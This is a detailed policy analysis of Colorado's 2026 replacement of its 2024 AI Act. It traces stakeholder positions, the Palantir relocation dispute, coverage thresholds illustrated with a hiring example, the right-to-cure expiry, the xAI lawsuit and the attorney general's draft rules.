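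For the duties that remained, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March proposal let schools rely on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. Schools subject to FERPA already let families inspect a student's records and ask for amendments. Under the proposal, a district could add the new information to its existing FERPA notices, handle correction requests through its records procedure, and use its ordinary complaint or appeal process for reconsideration. If the software rejected a student because of a wrongly recorded grade, the family would ask the school to fix the record, much as before.

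Gose said, "Instead of coming up with an extra process, we'll be able to follow FERPA." He added that most of what districts do would no longer trigger much paperwork, and that the state would not be imposing "unfunded mandates". The exclusions covered scheduling, classroom personalization and routine academic administration, which supports his claim about paperwork.

To use the shortcut, a district still had to offer families a reasonable way to request both a correction and a reconsideration, so a school whose procedures covered only errors in the records might have had to add a way to request reconsideration. The shortcut applied only to decisions about education. A district that used software to choose among applicants for a teaching job would have had the same duties as any other employer.

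The governor's office said hospitals were represented in the working group, but the press stories on the March release do not quote the Colorado Hospital Association. Its members had a great deal at stake because the draft exempted most of their decisions about patients. It is unclear whether the association considered the exemption sufficient in March.

### Palantir's move to Miami

On 17 February 2026, a month before the proposal came out, Colorado's largest publicly traded company, Palantir, announced on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses, gave no reason and did not answer a request for comment from CBS News (2026). Polis told reporters that day that he had not known about the move in advance and had asked to meet the company's executives, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

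Commentators soon blamed the AI law for Palantir's exit from Colorado. Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, wrote in Complete Colorado that "Palantir made no bones about what prompted the move" (*Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado*, 2026). An opinion piece in the Denver Gazette (2026) quoted a report that Palantir had cited Colorado's AI policy in an investor filing "as a reason for its exit".

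Palantir's annual report, published on the day of the announcement, does not support either statement. In a long section on legal risks, the company mentioned Colorado's law alongside the EU's AI Act and laws in California, Utah and Texas, and noted that Colorado's law "mirrors language and several provisions" of the European one. It warned that complying with AI legislation and voluntary commitments in general "may be difficult, onerous, and costly". Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain* reported that the company had called Colorado's law "onerous and costly", but those words covered the whole group of laws and commitments. The section does not connect any of these laws or commitments to the move.

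Palantir had already published the same warning about Colorado, word for word, in its quarterly report for September 2024, a copy of which is on the financial data site Equibles. If that warning was the reason for the move, Palantir had first stated it more than a year before it left.

Moving its headquarters to Florida also would not have exempted Palantir from the law, which applied to any developer doing business in Colorado, wherever it was based.

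The law may still have contributed to Palantir's departure. Companies don't have to explain such decisions to investors, and executives may have seen the law as one sign of an unfriendly state. In the Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026), Kelly Caufield, executive director of the Common Sense Institute, an economic think tank, said regulation was part of the decision but also pointed to a proposed graduated income tax. Palantir had other reasons to be uncomfortable in Denver, where it had faced vandalism outside its office and protests over its work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement. J.J. Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, spoke more generally of the state's declining competitiveness and called the departure a "wake up call".

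The cost to Colorado was equally uncertain because nobody outside Palantir knew how many workers would leave. Caufield's institute estimated that the state would lose $178 million in economic output if the company relocated 90 workers. It relied on a figure of 87 employees in Denver, but Polis said executives had told him the company had about 500 in the state.

The story still affected the debate. In the state Senate on 18 February, during discussion of a bill to decriminalize sex work, Republican Mark Baisley joked that Colorado was replacing the AI industry "with the prostitution industry", The Sum & Substance reported. The Gazette's story on the March release also mentioned Palantir's departure and its concern about the law. Palantir was now the obvious example for people who already believed the law would drive away employers, and Democrats had another reason to settle the matter before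 the session ended.

Caufield told Denver7 in March that she hoped for "a compromise package"; she did not ask for repeal. She said her institute had estimated a loss of 30,000 technology jobs if the 2024 law took effect as first written.

### National associations and calls for repeal

It is unclear how the national technology associations reacted to the proposal in March. Coltrain and Klamann, The Gazette, The Sum & Substance and The Colorado Sun reported on its release but did not quote TechNet, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Earlier letters give some idea of what three of these associations wanted.

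Representatives of NetChoice and CCIA signed TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025) on 21 August 2025, along with TechFreedom, the Independence Institute and other think tanks and companies. They asked the governor and legislators to delay the law until August 2027 and narrow its scope rather than repeal it, and to add safe harbors in line with standards that companies already used. They wrote that "clarity beats paperwork" and argued that current law already protected consumers in most cases.

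The March proposal reflected much of this thinking. It cut the paperwork and left discrimination to existing law. However, it would have taken effect seven months earlier than the signers wanted, and it offered a right to cure instead of a safe harbor. It also still applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so it did not resolve their complaint that the state would in effect regulate companies in other states.

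Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, had raised a more basic objection with the 2024 task force. Its letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), is dated 17 December 2025, but the task force had finished by then, so the association almost certainly wrote it in December 2024. It argued that legislators should have regulated harm rather than a technology, and that it was "difficult if not impossible" to define AI without covering all consumer software. It also warned that companies could avoid scrutiny by discriminating offline. For example, a landlord who rejected tenants on a hunch would have had none of the duties of one who used a scoring program.

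Chamber of Progress wanted a delay and separate rules for each sector to fill any gaps in existing civil rights law. The working group's proposal included the delay and allowed the attorney general to write guidance for each sector. But it kept a single law for all sectors, which still applied only to decisions that involved software. A landlord who judged tenants on a hunch would still have had no new duties, while one who used a scoring program would have had fewer than before, so the incentive to avoid software would have been weaker.

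Government Technology reported in March that some opponents rejected state regulation altogether and thought Colorado should wait for a federal framework. It did not name them, and none of the main stories on the proposal's release quotes anyone who called for outright repeal. Even these opponents needed some bill to pass before 30 June, and the working group's draft would at least have repealed the law they disliked most.

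## What did people object to in the rewrite's scope?

Few people publicly criticized the proposal's scope in March 2026, when it came out. Adam Fox, the patient advocate in the working group, came closest with a complaint about secrecy in health care. Lawyers and journalists pointed out gaps in the text without opposing it. Most direct objections date from May 2026 or later, when the legislature passed a nearly identical bill and the attorney general began writing rules for it. Consumer groups then complained that companies could avoid their responsibilities, and business groups that the law still covered too much.

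### Hospitals and insurers

Late in the talks, the working group was still debating whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. Coltrain and Klamann reported the debate on 17 March but did not name anyone on either side. The draft did not completely exempt either industry, which suggests a compromise.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon observed in March that the exemption would cover "most healthcare entities' AI activities" as long as they gave general notice. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's proposal would let hospitals combine this notice with their other notices about patients' rights. A patient might therefore read in her admission papers that the hospital used automated systems without ever learning that one of them had helped decide how long she waited for a specialist.

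The draft required hospitals to explain more when they used software to decide who qualified for discounted care. They had to describe the software's role, the types of information it relied on, and how to ask for a correction or a review. But they could do this in a general disclosure beforehand, so they did not have to write to the patients they refused.

The draft treated insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they were "subject to" Colorado's existing statute on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. Read literally, this wording meant that an insurer that violated the existing statute would still have counted as compliant with the new law, though the state could have punished it under the existing one. Health insurers seem to have had a second exemption, because HIPAA's "covered entities" include health plans as well as hospitals and doctors.

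In the People's Alliance launch statement of 24 March, which Towards Justice published, Fox said health care entities "shouldn't be able to hide their use of AI systems" when they harm people. The statement also cited unnamed studies linking automated decisions to more denied insurance claims and to different treatment recommendations for white and Black patients.

Fox did not mention the draft, which he had just helped to negotiate. He may have meant to criticize the exemption, or to defend the notices the draft required. He seems to have been asking for more than a general notice, which would not tell an injured patient that software had played a part in her case.

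The Colorado Hospital Association's known responses came later. In May it told Colorado Politics that health care is already highly regulated and that patients have extensive protections "regardless of the technology used". It also supported additional safeguards for patients when no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool. After the session, it argued on its website that the 2024 law's "sweeping scope" and reporting requirements had put hospitals and patients at risk. It wrote that health care, unlike other industries, already had strict laws on privacy, discrimination and standards of care.

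A patient who receives bad treatment can rely on those laws whether or not software contributed. But Fox complained that patients don't know about the software, and the association's answers do not address that.

The Colorado General Assembly addressed part of the problem in a separate law, *HB26-1139* (2026). It bars insurers from denying coverage as medically unnecessary based solely on an AI system's output, and it requires a licensed clinician or another qualified professional to review the case.

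### The "materially influence" threshold

The March draft covered more kinds of software than the 2024 law but fewer of their uses, so two law firms' seemingly conflicting descriptions of its reach can both be right. Mayer Brown wrote that "materially influence" was a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor". Covington's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) called the draft's definitions "arguably broader" than the old ones but noted that new exceptions would narrow the scope.

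Consumer groups had the most reason to object to the higher threshold. In 2024 the Public Interest Coalition praised the original law's broad definition for "making it harder for companies to evade the law". None of its members seems to have repeated this point publicly in March 2026.

Evasion came up again after the attorney general's office drafted rules for the 2026 act. At a hearing on 26 October, Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would allow deployers "to continue to avoid responsibility". EPIC still called the proposed rules a positive step.

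### A recruiter who reads 20 of 400 applications

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank 400 applicants for a nursing job, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The health care exemption does not apply, because this is an employment decision. The hospital would have had duties under the March proposal only if the ranking materially influenced the outcome.

An advocate for the rejected applicants would first cite the draft's wording, which listed "constraining" and "ranking" among the ways an output can affect a decision. The software narrowed the recruiter's choice to 20 people, and no human considered the other 380.

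The draft excluded tools used "solely" to organize applications for a human, so the hospital could reply that its software did only that. This argument is weak because ranking people goes beyond organizing their papers. A stronger argument is that the ranking did not change the result, because the draft required an actual effect on the outcome and an applicant in 350th place might have lost under any method.

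The strength of each argument depends on which applicant is complaining:

| Applicant | Argument for coverage | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 12th; the recruiter reads her application and rejects her | The ranking determined whom she competed against | A person judged her application, and the ranking had only helped her |
| Ranked 150th; nobody reads her application | Her rank was the only reason nobody considered her | The recruiter would have preferred other candidates anyway |
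| Has no nursing license; a fixed rule removes her | The software rejected her without a person's involvement | Any recruiter would have had to reject her |

The applicant in 150th place has the best case. The hospital can't easily show that she would have been rejected anyway, because nobody read her application. Her case would have been even easier under the 2024 law, which only required that the ranking assist the decision and be capable of altering it.

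The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 also favor her. They presume material influence in certain circumstances unless the company proves otherwise. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that the presumption covers outputs used to screen what the decision-maker sees, if those outputs are consistent with the final outcome. The firm, which represents employers, concluded that the presumption would apply to any recruiter who hires from the top of a ranking.

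The rules also had to define when an output is too minor to count. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, compared the two standards the attorney general requested comment on. Under one, an output was minor only if its impact was trifling or incidental. Under the other, it was minor if it was not a substantial factor, and a company could point to a knowledgeable decision-maker who had analyzed other information and had the authority to reach a different result. According to Byte Back, the second standard would make it easier for companies to escape the law.

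The attorney general's office chose that second standard in its interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). This helps the hospital with the 12th-place applicant, whose application the recruiter read and judged. It should not help with the 150th-place applicant, because no decision-maker analyzed anything about her. To avoid the law, the hospital would need the recruiter to read many more applications, which would remove much of the reason for buying the software.

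### Business objections that the law still covered too much

Argento and Gordon, who advise employers, warned in March that the draft would capture many automated processes that the 2024 law did not treat as AI. Two national associations made similar objections later, during the rulemaking. The business members of the working group did not publicly complain in March that the draft's scope was too wide.

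In July, the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected to covering any output that was more than a minor factor in a decision, and asked Colorado's attorney general to tighten the standard. It called this a "significantly lower threshold" than the one in California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (CCIA, 2026).

California's test would exempt many tools that advise a human, such as a credit score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence. It would help the hospital less, because although the recruiter made a real choice among the 20 applicants she read about, the software arguably replaced her judgment of the other 380.

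Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 26 October, objected to the presumption, under which an output counts against a company when the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matches it. Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. Crenshaw also argued that the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", since a careful human will agree more often with a more accurate tool.

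A person can agree with a program without relying on it, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The hospital can show what its recruiter read and what authority she had, while the applicant has no access to that information. Without a presumption, a company could claim independent judgment in every case and the attorney general would have to disprove it.

The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an automatic cut-off, because these "exercise no discretion of their own". The interim draft already let companies cite consistently applied cut-offs to rebut the presumption, but the Chamber wanted such tools excluded from the start.

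The argument is persuasive for the applicant without a nursing license, because the rule is obvious and she can easily find out about it. It is much weaker for a program that automatically rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. That rule would exclude many women who had stayed home with small children, and they would have as much reason to want an explanation as people rejected by a more sophisticated program that exercises discretion.

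### Summaries, chatbots and legal services

No stakeholder seems to have objected in March to excluding routine tools and chatbots. Adam Burrows, the investor in the working group, defended the narrower coverage. He told Coltrain and Klamann that the proposal would clean up the 2024 law's definitions and give businesses clearer guidance.

Critics could have objected that the draft's definition of ADMT excludes tools that only summarize information for a human, even if the human relies on nothing else. Suppose a program summarizes nurses' job applications but omits one applicant's experience in intensive care, and a recruiter rejects her based on the summary. Because the program produced no score or ranking, the draft apparently would not cover it, even though the omission led to her rejection. Fisher Phillips called the same exclusion in the 2026 rules "helpful" for employers.

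Under the chatbot exclusion, an employer who asks a chatbot to choose a nurse would face the same uncertainty as the landlord who asks one to choose a tenant.

The March proposal removed legal services from the list of consequential decisions without public explanation. Mayer Brown noted the removal, but nobody appears to have publicly defended or opposed it that month. The change could affect people who can't afford a lawyer. For example, if a private legal aid office used software to choose which tenants facing eviction to represent, the 2024 law would have covered the decision. Under the March proposal, the office would not have had to tell the tenants it turned away that software had scored them.

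### The lost duty to look for discrimination

The proposal's largest reduction was in companies' obligations. On 18 March, the journalist Miller (2026), in *Colorado AI Act would be transformed by working group's proposed changes*, described a change from a "broad, risk-management-based anti-discrimination regime" to a narrower framework driven by disclosure. The consumer groups in the working group did not publicly object in March to losing the duty of care or the impact assessments.

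Advocates and academics discussed the loss more openly in May, when the bill contained the same omissions. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had signed the coalition's letter in 2024, told the Miami Herald that the bill "puts it more on the individual". Instead of having to check that a system was free of risk before using it, companies would tell people about the system and give them some ability to correct a bad decision afterward. Hall compared the change to going from a walk back to a crawl, but still thought the bill provided "some traction for accountability".

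Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who works on policy at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more critical in the same story. She called dropping the risk assessments "the wrong choice", saying they can prevent bias before it affects someone who needs health care or a loan. Although she sympathized with small companies, she said the assessments "might be burdensome, but that doesn't mean they're not good".

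Senator Rodriguez defended the rewrite, although he would have liked to keep the assessments. He said startups and their investors had resisted them most, because small firms would struggle more than large ones to comply. Jim Samuel, a Rutgers University professor who studies AI, also defended the rewrite. He doubted that anyone could remove bias from data that biased humans had produced. He thought attempts to adjust the data would have unintended consequences, and preferred transparency.

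The U.S. Justice Department went further and objected to the duty itself. When it joined xAI's lawsuit in April, it argued that the 2024 law "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate", according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026).

Samuel was responding to a demand for perfect data, but the 2024 law required only reasonable care. Even without perfect data, a company can learn a lot by comparing how often its software rejects people from different groups. Samuel also said that if a lender rejected his credit application, "I need to have an explanation for why," which the March proposal did not guarantee.

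### What a person would have to know to use existing law

The main reply to these objections was that the draft left existing laws against discrimination in place. In May, the People's Alliance endorsed the final bill partly for this reason. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reported that the alliance's spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination.

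To use that path, a rejected applicant would first have to know that software had influenced the decision. The March proposal's notices would have helped her find out, provided the hospital accepted that its software met the threshold.

She would then need some sign that the software treated people like her worse than others. Suppose 200 women and 200 men applied for the nursing job, and the top 20 contained 4 women and 16 men. The software advanced 2 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men. That gap doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the men might have been better qualified, but it would be a good reason to investigate. A rejected woman can't see the gap, because she knows only that she didn't get an interview, which is also all that most of the men know.

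The hospital could calculate those percentages if it recorded applicants' sex, but the draft would not have required it to. If the woman sued, she could ask the court to order the hospital to hand over its data. But she or her lawyer would first need enough suspicion to bring a case.

A fuller explanation of the rejection could raise that suspicion. Some witnesses at the Senate hearing on 5 May asked for more transparency in the disclosures, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The attorney general's draft rules of August would increase transparency. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), companies would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and identify any inferences or scores behind them.

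In one of the department's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant because of inferences about socioeconomic status drawn from the applicant's employment history and location. The employer would have to disclose that reason. An applicant from a mostly Black neighborhood might then suspect that location was a proxy for race and take the notice to a lawyer. Under the March draft, the applicant might have learned only that the employer had used an automated score.

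Business groups resisted some of this detail. In October, Crenshaw objected to giving final scores and rankings to people who asked for their data, arguing that someone could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. The Chamber preferred giving people the categories of data behind a score. The score itself is more useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because applicants with similar qualifications could compare theirs.

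### Human review only where "commercially reasonable"

The March proposal offered human review only "if available" and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Government Technology took this wording to mean that review was not guaranteed. This was a reporter's interpretation, published that month, and no consumer group is on record making the same objection in March.

In defense of the limit, companies and educational institutions had warned that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff, as The Sum & Substance reported. In the nursing example, if all 380 applicants whom the recruiter never considered asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the hospital would need 95 hours of staff time to fill one job. Few employers would accept that, and it would defeat the purpose of ranking the applications. But many applicants would probably not ask, and the draft could have limited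 the number or length of reviews instead of letting cost excuse a company altogether.

According to Byte Back, what counts as commercially reasonable under the attorney general's August rules would depend on how serious and reversible the harm was, the company's size and capacity, and whether it had qualified reviewers. The rules would presume a review to be reasonable if the person faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. That would help many renters, but a nurse who missed one job interview could probably apply elsewhere, so the hospital could argue that her loss was not severe enough.

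The August rules would also bar reviewers from using an ADMT for the review and require companies to protect them from pressure by managers. Crenshaw complained in October that the interim rules on human review were still more prescriptive than the statute, which in the Chamber's view required only a trained person with the authority to override the decision. Strict standards make each review more valuable to the person who gets it but also more expensive, so a company can more easily argue that a review is not commercially reasonable.

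## Which of the requested changes reached the final law?

Very few of the requested changes reached the 2026 act, which kept nearly all of the March proposal. Senator Rodriguez won the most important change, an end date for companies' right to cure, and the act slightly strengthened the right to human review. It did not restore impact assessments or the duty of care, and individuals still cannot sue under the law. Some of the arguments from March then continued at the attorney general's office, which had until 1 January 2027 to write rules.

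### From bill to law in two weeks

Rodriguez introduced the bill on Friday 1 May. The official bill history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows how quickly it moved. A Senate committee approved it 5 to 0 on 5 May, and the full Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May. The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, again 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Legislators adopted six amendments to the bill.

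Members of both parties voted for the act. Mark Baisley, the Republican senator who joked in February about Colorado losing its AI industry, is one of its sponsors.

### What changed between the draft and the act

Rodriguez told Colorado Politics that the bill was "98%" the working group's proposal, and Colorado Newsline called the two texts "virtually identical" apart from the right to cure. Both were describing the bill before most of the amendments. The act that the Colorado General Assembly finally passed differs from the draft in several other ways:

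| | March proposal | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Right to cure | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; ends on 1 January 2030 |
| Human review | People may request it, if commercially reasonable | Companies must provide it on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Correcting data | Unclear whether the right covers data on employees | Covers employees and job applicants, but only after an adverse outcome |
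| Rules the attorney general must write | On notices after an adverse outcome | Also on correction and human review |
| Health care providers | Mostly exempt if they do business in Colorado | Mostly exempt only if they operate from a location in Colorado |
| Medical devices | No exemption | Exempt if the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees them |
| Facial recognition to prevent fraud | Excluded only if its sole purpose is to confirm identity | Apparently excluded altogether |

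The final law kept the coverage threshold, the seven fields, the division of liability and the shortcut for schools almost word for word. This is close to what Furman and Gose hoped for in March.

The act strengthened the requirement for **human review**. The draft only required companies to explain how to request a review "if available". The act drops that phrase and requires companies to offer a review. They can still refuse because of cost, so the change only partly addresses the complaint that the draft guaranteed nothing.

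The act settles a question about the right to **correction** that Argento and Gordon raised in March. It overrides the exceptions in Colorado's privacy law that would have kept employees and job applicants from using that right. But unlike the draft, the act also ties the right to an adverse outcome, so a nurse who suspects an error in her file apparently can't use this law to fix it until she has lost a promotion.

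The **health care** exemption became narrower in one respect and wider in another. For example, a Texas telehealth company that uses software to decide which Colorado patients it will treat must now meet all of a deployer's duties, while a Denver hospital using the same software only has to give patients a general notice. The Colorado Hospital Association had supported extra safeguards in such cases, so this change probably pleased its members. The new exemption for medical devices helps manufacturers. Neither change helps the patients Adam Fox worried about in March, because a Colorado hospital still does not have to tell an injured patient that software played a part in her care.

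The **facial recognition** change may have been an accident. The draft put fraud prevention, cybersecurity and sanctions compliance in one clause, with a limit on facial recognition that applied to all three. The act splits the clause and applies the limit only to sanctions compliance. If a bank scanned loan applicants' faces for resemblances to known fraudsters and turned some people away, the draft would probably have covered that decision, but the act probably does not.

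Legislators also changed the exclusion for chatbots. Under the act, a chatbot loses its exclusion if "a person" intends it for a consequential decision. Read literally, "a person" includes a landlord who pastes in ten rental applications and asks which tenant to choose. A chatbot company could argue that the landlord's intent is irrelevant because the rest of the clause concerns things sellers do, such as advertising and configuring a product.

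The working group had dropped the 2024 law's requirement that companies tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, but legislators partly restored it in a different law passed in the same session. House Bill 26-1263, known as the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are talking to AI. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it targets general-purpose services offered to the public, so it may not cover every customer service bot.

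The act also sets aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that it will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Weiser worried in 2025 about having to police every deployer. With so little extra staff, his office will probably have to rely on complaints.

### The right to cure

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft included a right to cure, though press accounts from May disagree about where the right came from. The draft has a subsection titled "Notice and opportunity to cure", which gives companies ninety days, and Clark Hill described the same period when it analyzed the proposal. The text is labeled "Version: KILO", and Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* identifies the KILO draft as the group's. Colorado Politics reported that the issue had been a sticking point and wrongly said that the working group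 "did not include it in their draft". The newspaper's source seems to have been Adam Burrows, who was objecting to the bill's expiry date. He may have meant that the group's draft had no expiry date, which is correct.

The act shortens the cure period and also changes when the attorney general must offer one. Under the draft, he had to offer it for any violation that was not knowing or repeated. Now he has to offer it only if he thinks a cure is possible. For example, if a landlord never told a renter that software had scored her, and the apartment has since gone to someone else, the attorney general could decide that a late notice would not cure the violation and go straight to court.

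In one respect, though, the act may be more lenient toward companies than the draft. The draft expressly let the attorney general seek a court order against a company that had already fixed its mistake. The act omits this provision and lets him sue if the company "fails to cure" within 60 days, which suggests that a company that fixes its mistake in time faces no action.

From January 2028 the attorney general must report to legislators each year on how many cure periods he has offered and how many companies failed to use them. This duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure, which expires on 1 January 2030. Legislators will probably see only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, before they have to decide whether to renew the subsection.

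Rodriguez demanded the expiry date. Colorado Newsline reported that he told senators the draft's version was a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and that by 2030 people who build the technology should know "if they're giving a disclosure".

Burrows replied that a startup founded two years from now should have the same chance to learn the rules as an existing company. Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver shopping app Ibotta, asked lawmakers to reconsider. He told The Colorado Sun that before companies face fines, they should be able to fix a problem they might not know about.

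Rodriguez's argument holds for companies that will have had three years under the law, but Burrows was talking about companies that don't exist yet. However, the attorney general can still choose to warn a new company after 2030, and the basic duty to tell people that software helped judge them is not hard to understand. Burrows' argument is stronger for the details of the notices, which depend on long and technical rules.

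### Who held to the deal in May

In March, Rodriguez was pleased that the group had kept "the important parts", but he sounded gloomier on 5 May, when he told the Senate committee that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blamed the technology companies' spending and said that with the money that had gone into the fight, "we could have probably built a wing here at the Capitol". The law doesn't require testing, but "no requirements" is an exaggeration, since companies have to give notices, correct data and keep records.

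After the final vote he told The Colorado Sun, "Everybody lost and everybody won." The text had hardly changed between March and May, and most of the changes were in his favor. Perhaps he had read it more closely, or no longer had to keep the business groups negotiating.

The **People's Alliance for Responsible Technology** did not mention the proposal when the group launched in March. On 1 May, Dennis Dougherty said the alliance was "cautiously optimistic" and would "keep our eye on required disclosures to workers, patients and consumers". After the bill passed, alliance spokesperson Kjersten Forseth called it "a good first step". The alliance had demanded "recourse when companies cause harm", and it accepted a law that leaves recourse to the attorney general and to existing discrimination law.

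On the business side, Loren Furman registered the Chamber of Commerce's position as "amend" but said the bill was probably as strong as it could be. Colorado Politics did not report which amendment the Chamber wanted. Burrows called the bill "a massive improvement" over the 2024 law, and Leach also preferred it. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, who had voted for the draft with targeted revisions, said it "represents meaningful progress". None of them withdrew support over the expiry date.

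Adam Fox defended the compromise by telling senators that any change from outside the working group "must be thoroughly vetted", because it might upset the balance. The expiry date was such a change, on a subject that had divided the group, and the deal survived it. The deal may therefore have been less fragile than the group's members claimed. But this change came from the one legislator whose sponsorship they could not do without, and an advocate asking for impact assessments would have had much less leverage.

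Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, repeated the consumer coalition's 2024 argument. He voted yes because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from "black boxes" that decide who gets a job or a home. He wanted consumers to be able to sue, and promised to make the legislature debate the law again.

### How the xAI lawsuit changed the pressure

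Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April, arguing that it was "unconstitutionally vague" and "invites arbitrary enforcement". The Justice Department then joined the case. When Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, the law's supporters lost most of their bargaining power just before the bill came out.

xAI's lawsuit does not seem to have shaped the text. The working group had finished its draft three weeks before xAI sued, and the draft already omitted the duty to prevent discrimination and the related assessments, the parts of the 2024 law that the Justice Department attacked. But the suit made it harder to put them back, because a legislator who restored impact assessments in May would have been reviving the main target of a federal lawsuit.

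The dispute continued after Colorado replaced the law. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought xAI's challenge might still delay the new act (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). By July the FTC was unsatisfied even with the narrower law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The vagueness argument could also come back, because the act leaves the attorney general to clarify terms like "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable."

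### The August draft rules

The Colorado attorney general's office took informal comments until 13 July and filed its draft rules on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Fisher Phillips told employers that the draft rules "go well beyond the statute" in setting out what to tell rejected applicants, who may conduct a human review, and what records to keep.

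The biggest addition was the 2024 law's duty to give the principal reasons for a refusal, which the Colorado Department of Law revived. A company could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", but it could comply by telling an applicant that it had relied on credit score and length of employment.

If a score was one of the main reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one of the department's examples, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit because software scored her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The notice has to include that number and state that it came from her rental history and credit score. The Denver renter's notice would therefore have included her score of 48 and the data behind it. The March proposal did not require either in the notice, though she could have asked for the types and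 sources of data.

Companies could argue that the attorney general has no power to restore a duty the legislature left out. The act directs him to "clarify and implement" its disclosure requirements but does not mention principal reasons. His best reply is that the legislature also asked for "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions", and a notice that omits the reason for a refusal is hardly meaningful. The working group deliberately left the content of the notices to rulemaking, so each side can claim to be upholding the deal.

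The draft rules did not bring back testing for discrimination. Under the closest provision, developers' instructions should include ways to monitor the technology, such as "the collection and analysis of aggregate data" where appropriate. A landlord who followed such instructions might notice that the software rejected Black applicants more often, but the provision does not itself require the landlord to do the monitoring.

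In its August draft, the department also addressed the long-standing dispute over how much companies may keep secret. A developer could withhold only trade secrets and information that other laws protect. It would have to cite its legal authority for withholding anything, and still give the deployer enough information to meet the act's requirements.

Another rule dealt with products built on other companies' models. A company that builds a hiring program on someone else's large language model must obtain, as far as it can, any documentation the model's developer has prepared under the act, and pass it on to its customers. Without this rule, an employer might receive a description of the hiring program but nothing about the model inside it.

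### The October draft and the hearing

The office had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October. That draft uses the narrower of two tests for when software counts as influencing a decision, as businesses had wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed that choice but still objected to much of the rest of the draft.

At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint about time was predictable because the act had kept the working group's tight schedule almost unchanged.

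Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules, or at minimum staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only an assurance, in a cover letter, that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this assurance did not bind the office or include examples of such violations.

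That is a fair criticism of a promise in a cover letter. But companies already have some protection, since until 2030 the act lets them fix most violations within 60 days without penalty. Delaying the rules also would not delay the act, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so for a year companies would have to comply with the statute's brief wording and guess at the details.

The **right to cure** came up again. The Chamber wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations, which get no grace period, as systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. This is reasonable for "repeated" violations, because a large lender will make occasional mistakes among thousands of notices. But it fits "knowing" violations badly, because a company that deliberately withheld even one notice would have broken the law knowingly.

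The Chamber and the department also disagreed about how specifically companies should disclose their **sources of personal data**. The October draft required deployers to name their sources, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. It also presumed that a deployer knew where its vendors got their information. Crenshaw wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records", and argued that the act's reference to "types, categories, and sources" of data would make no sense if companies had to name every source.

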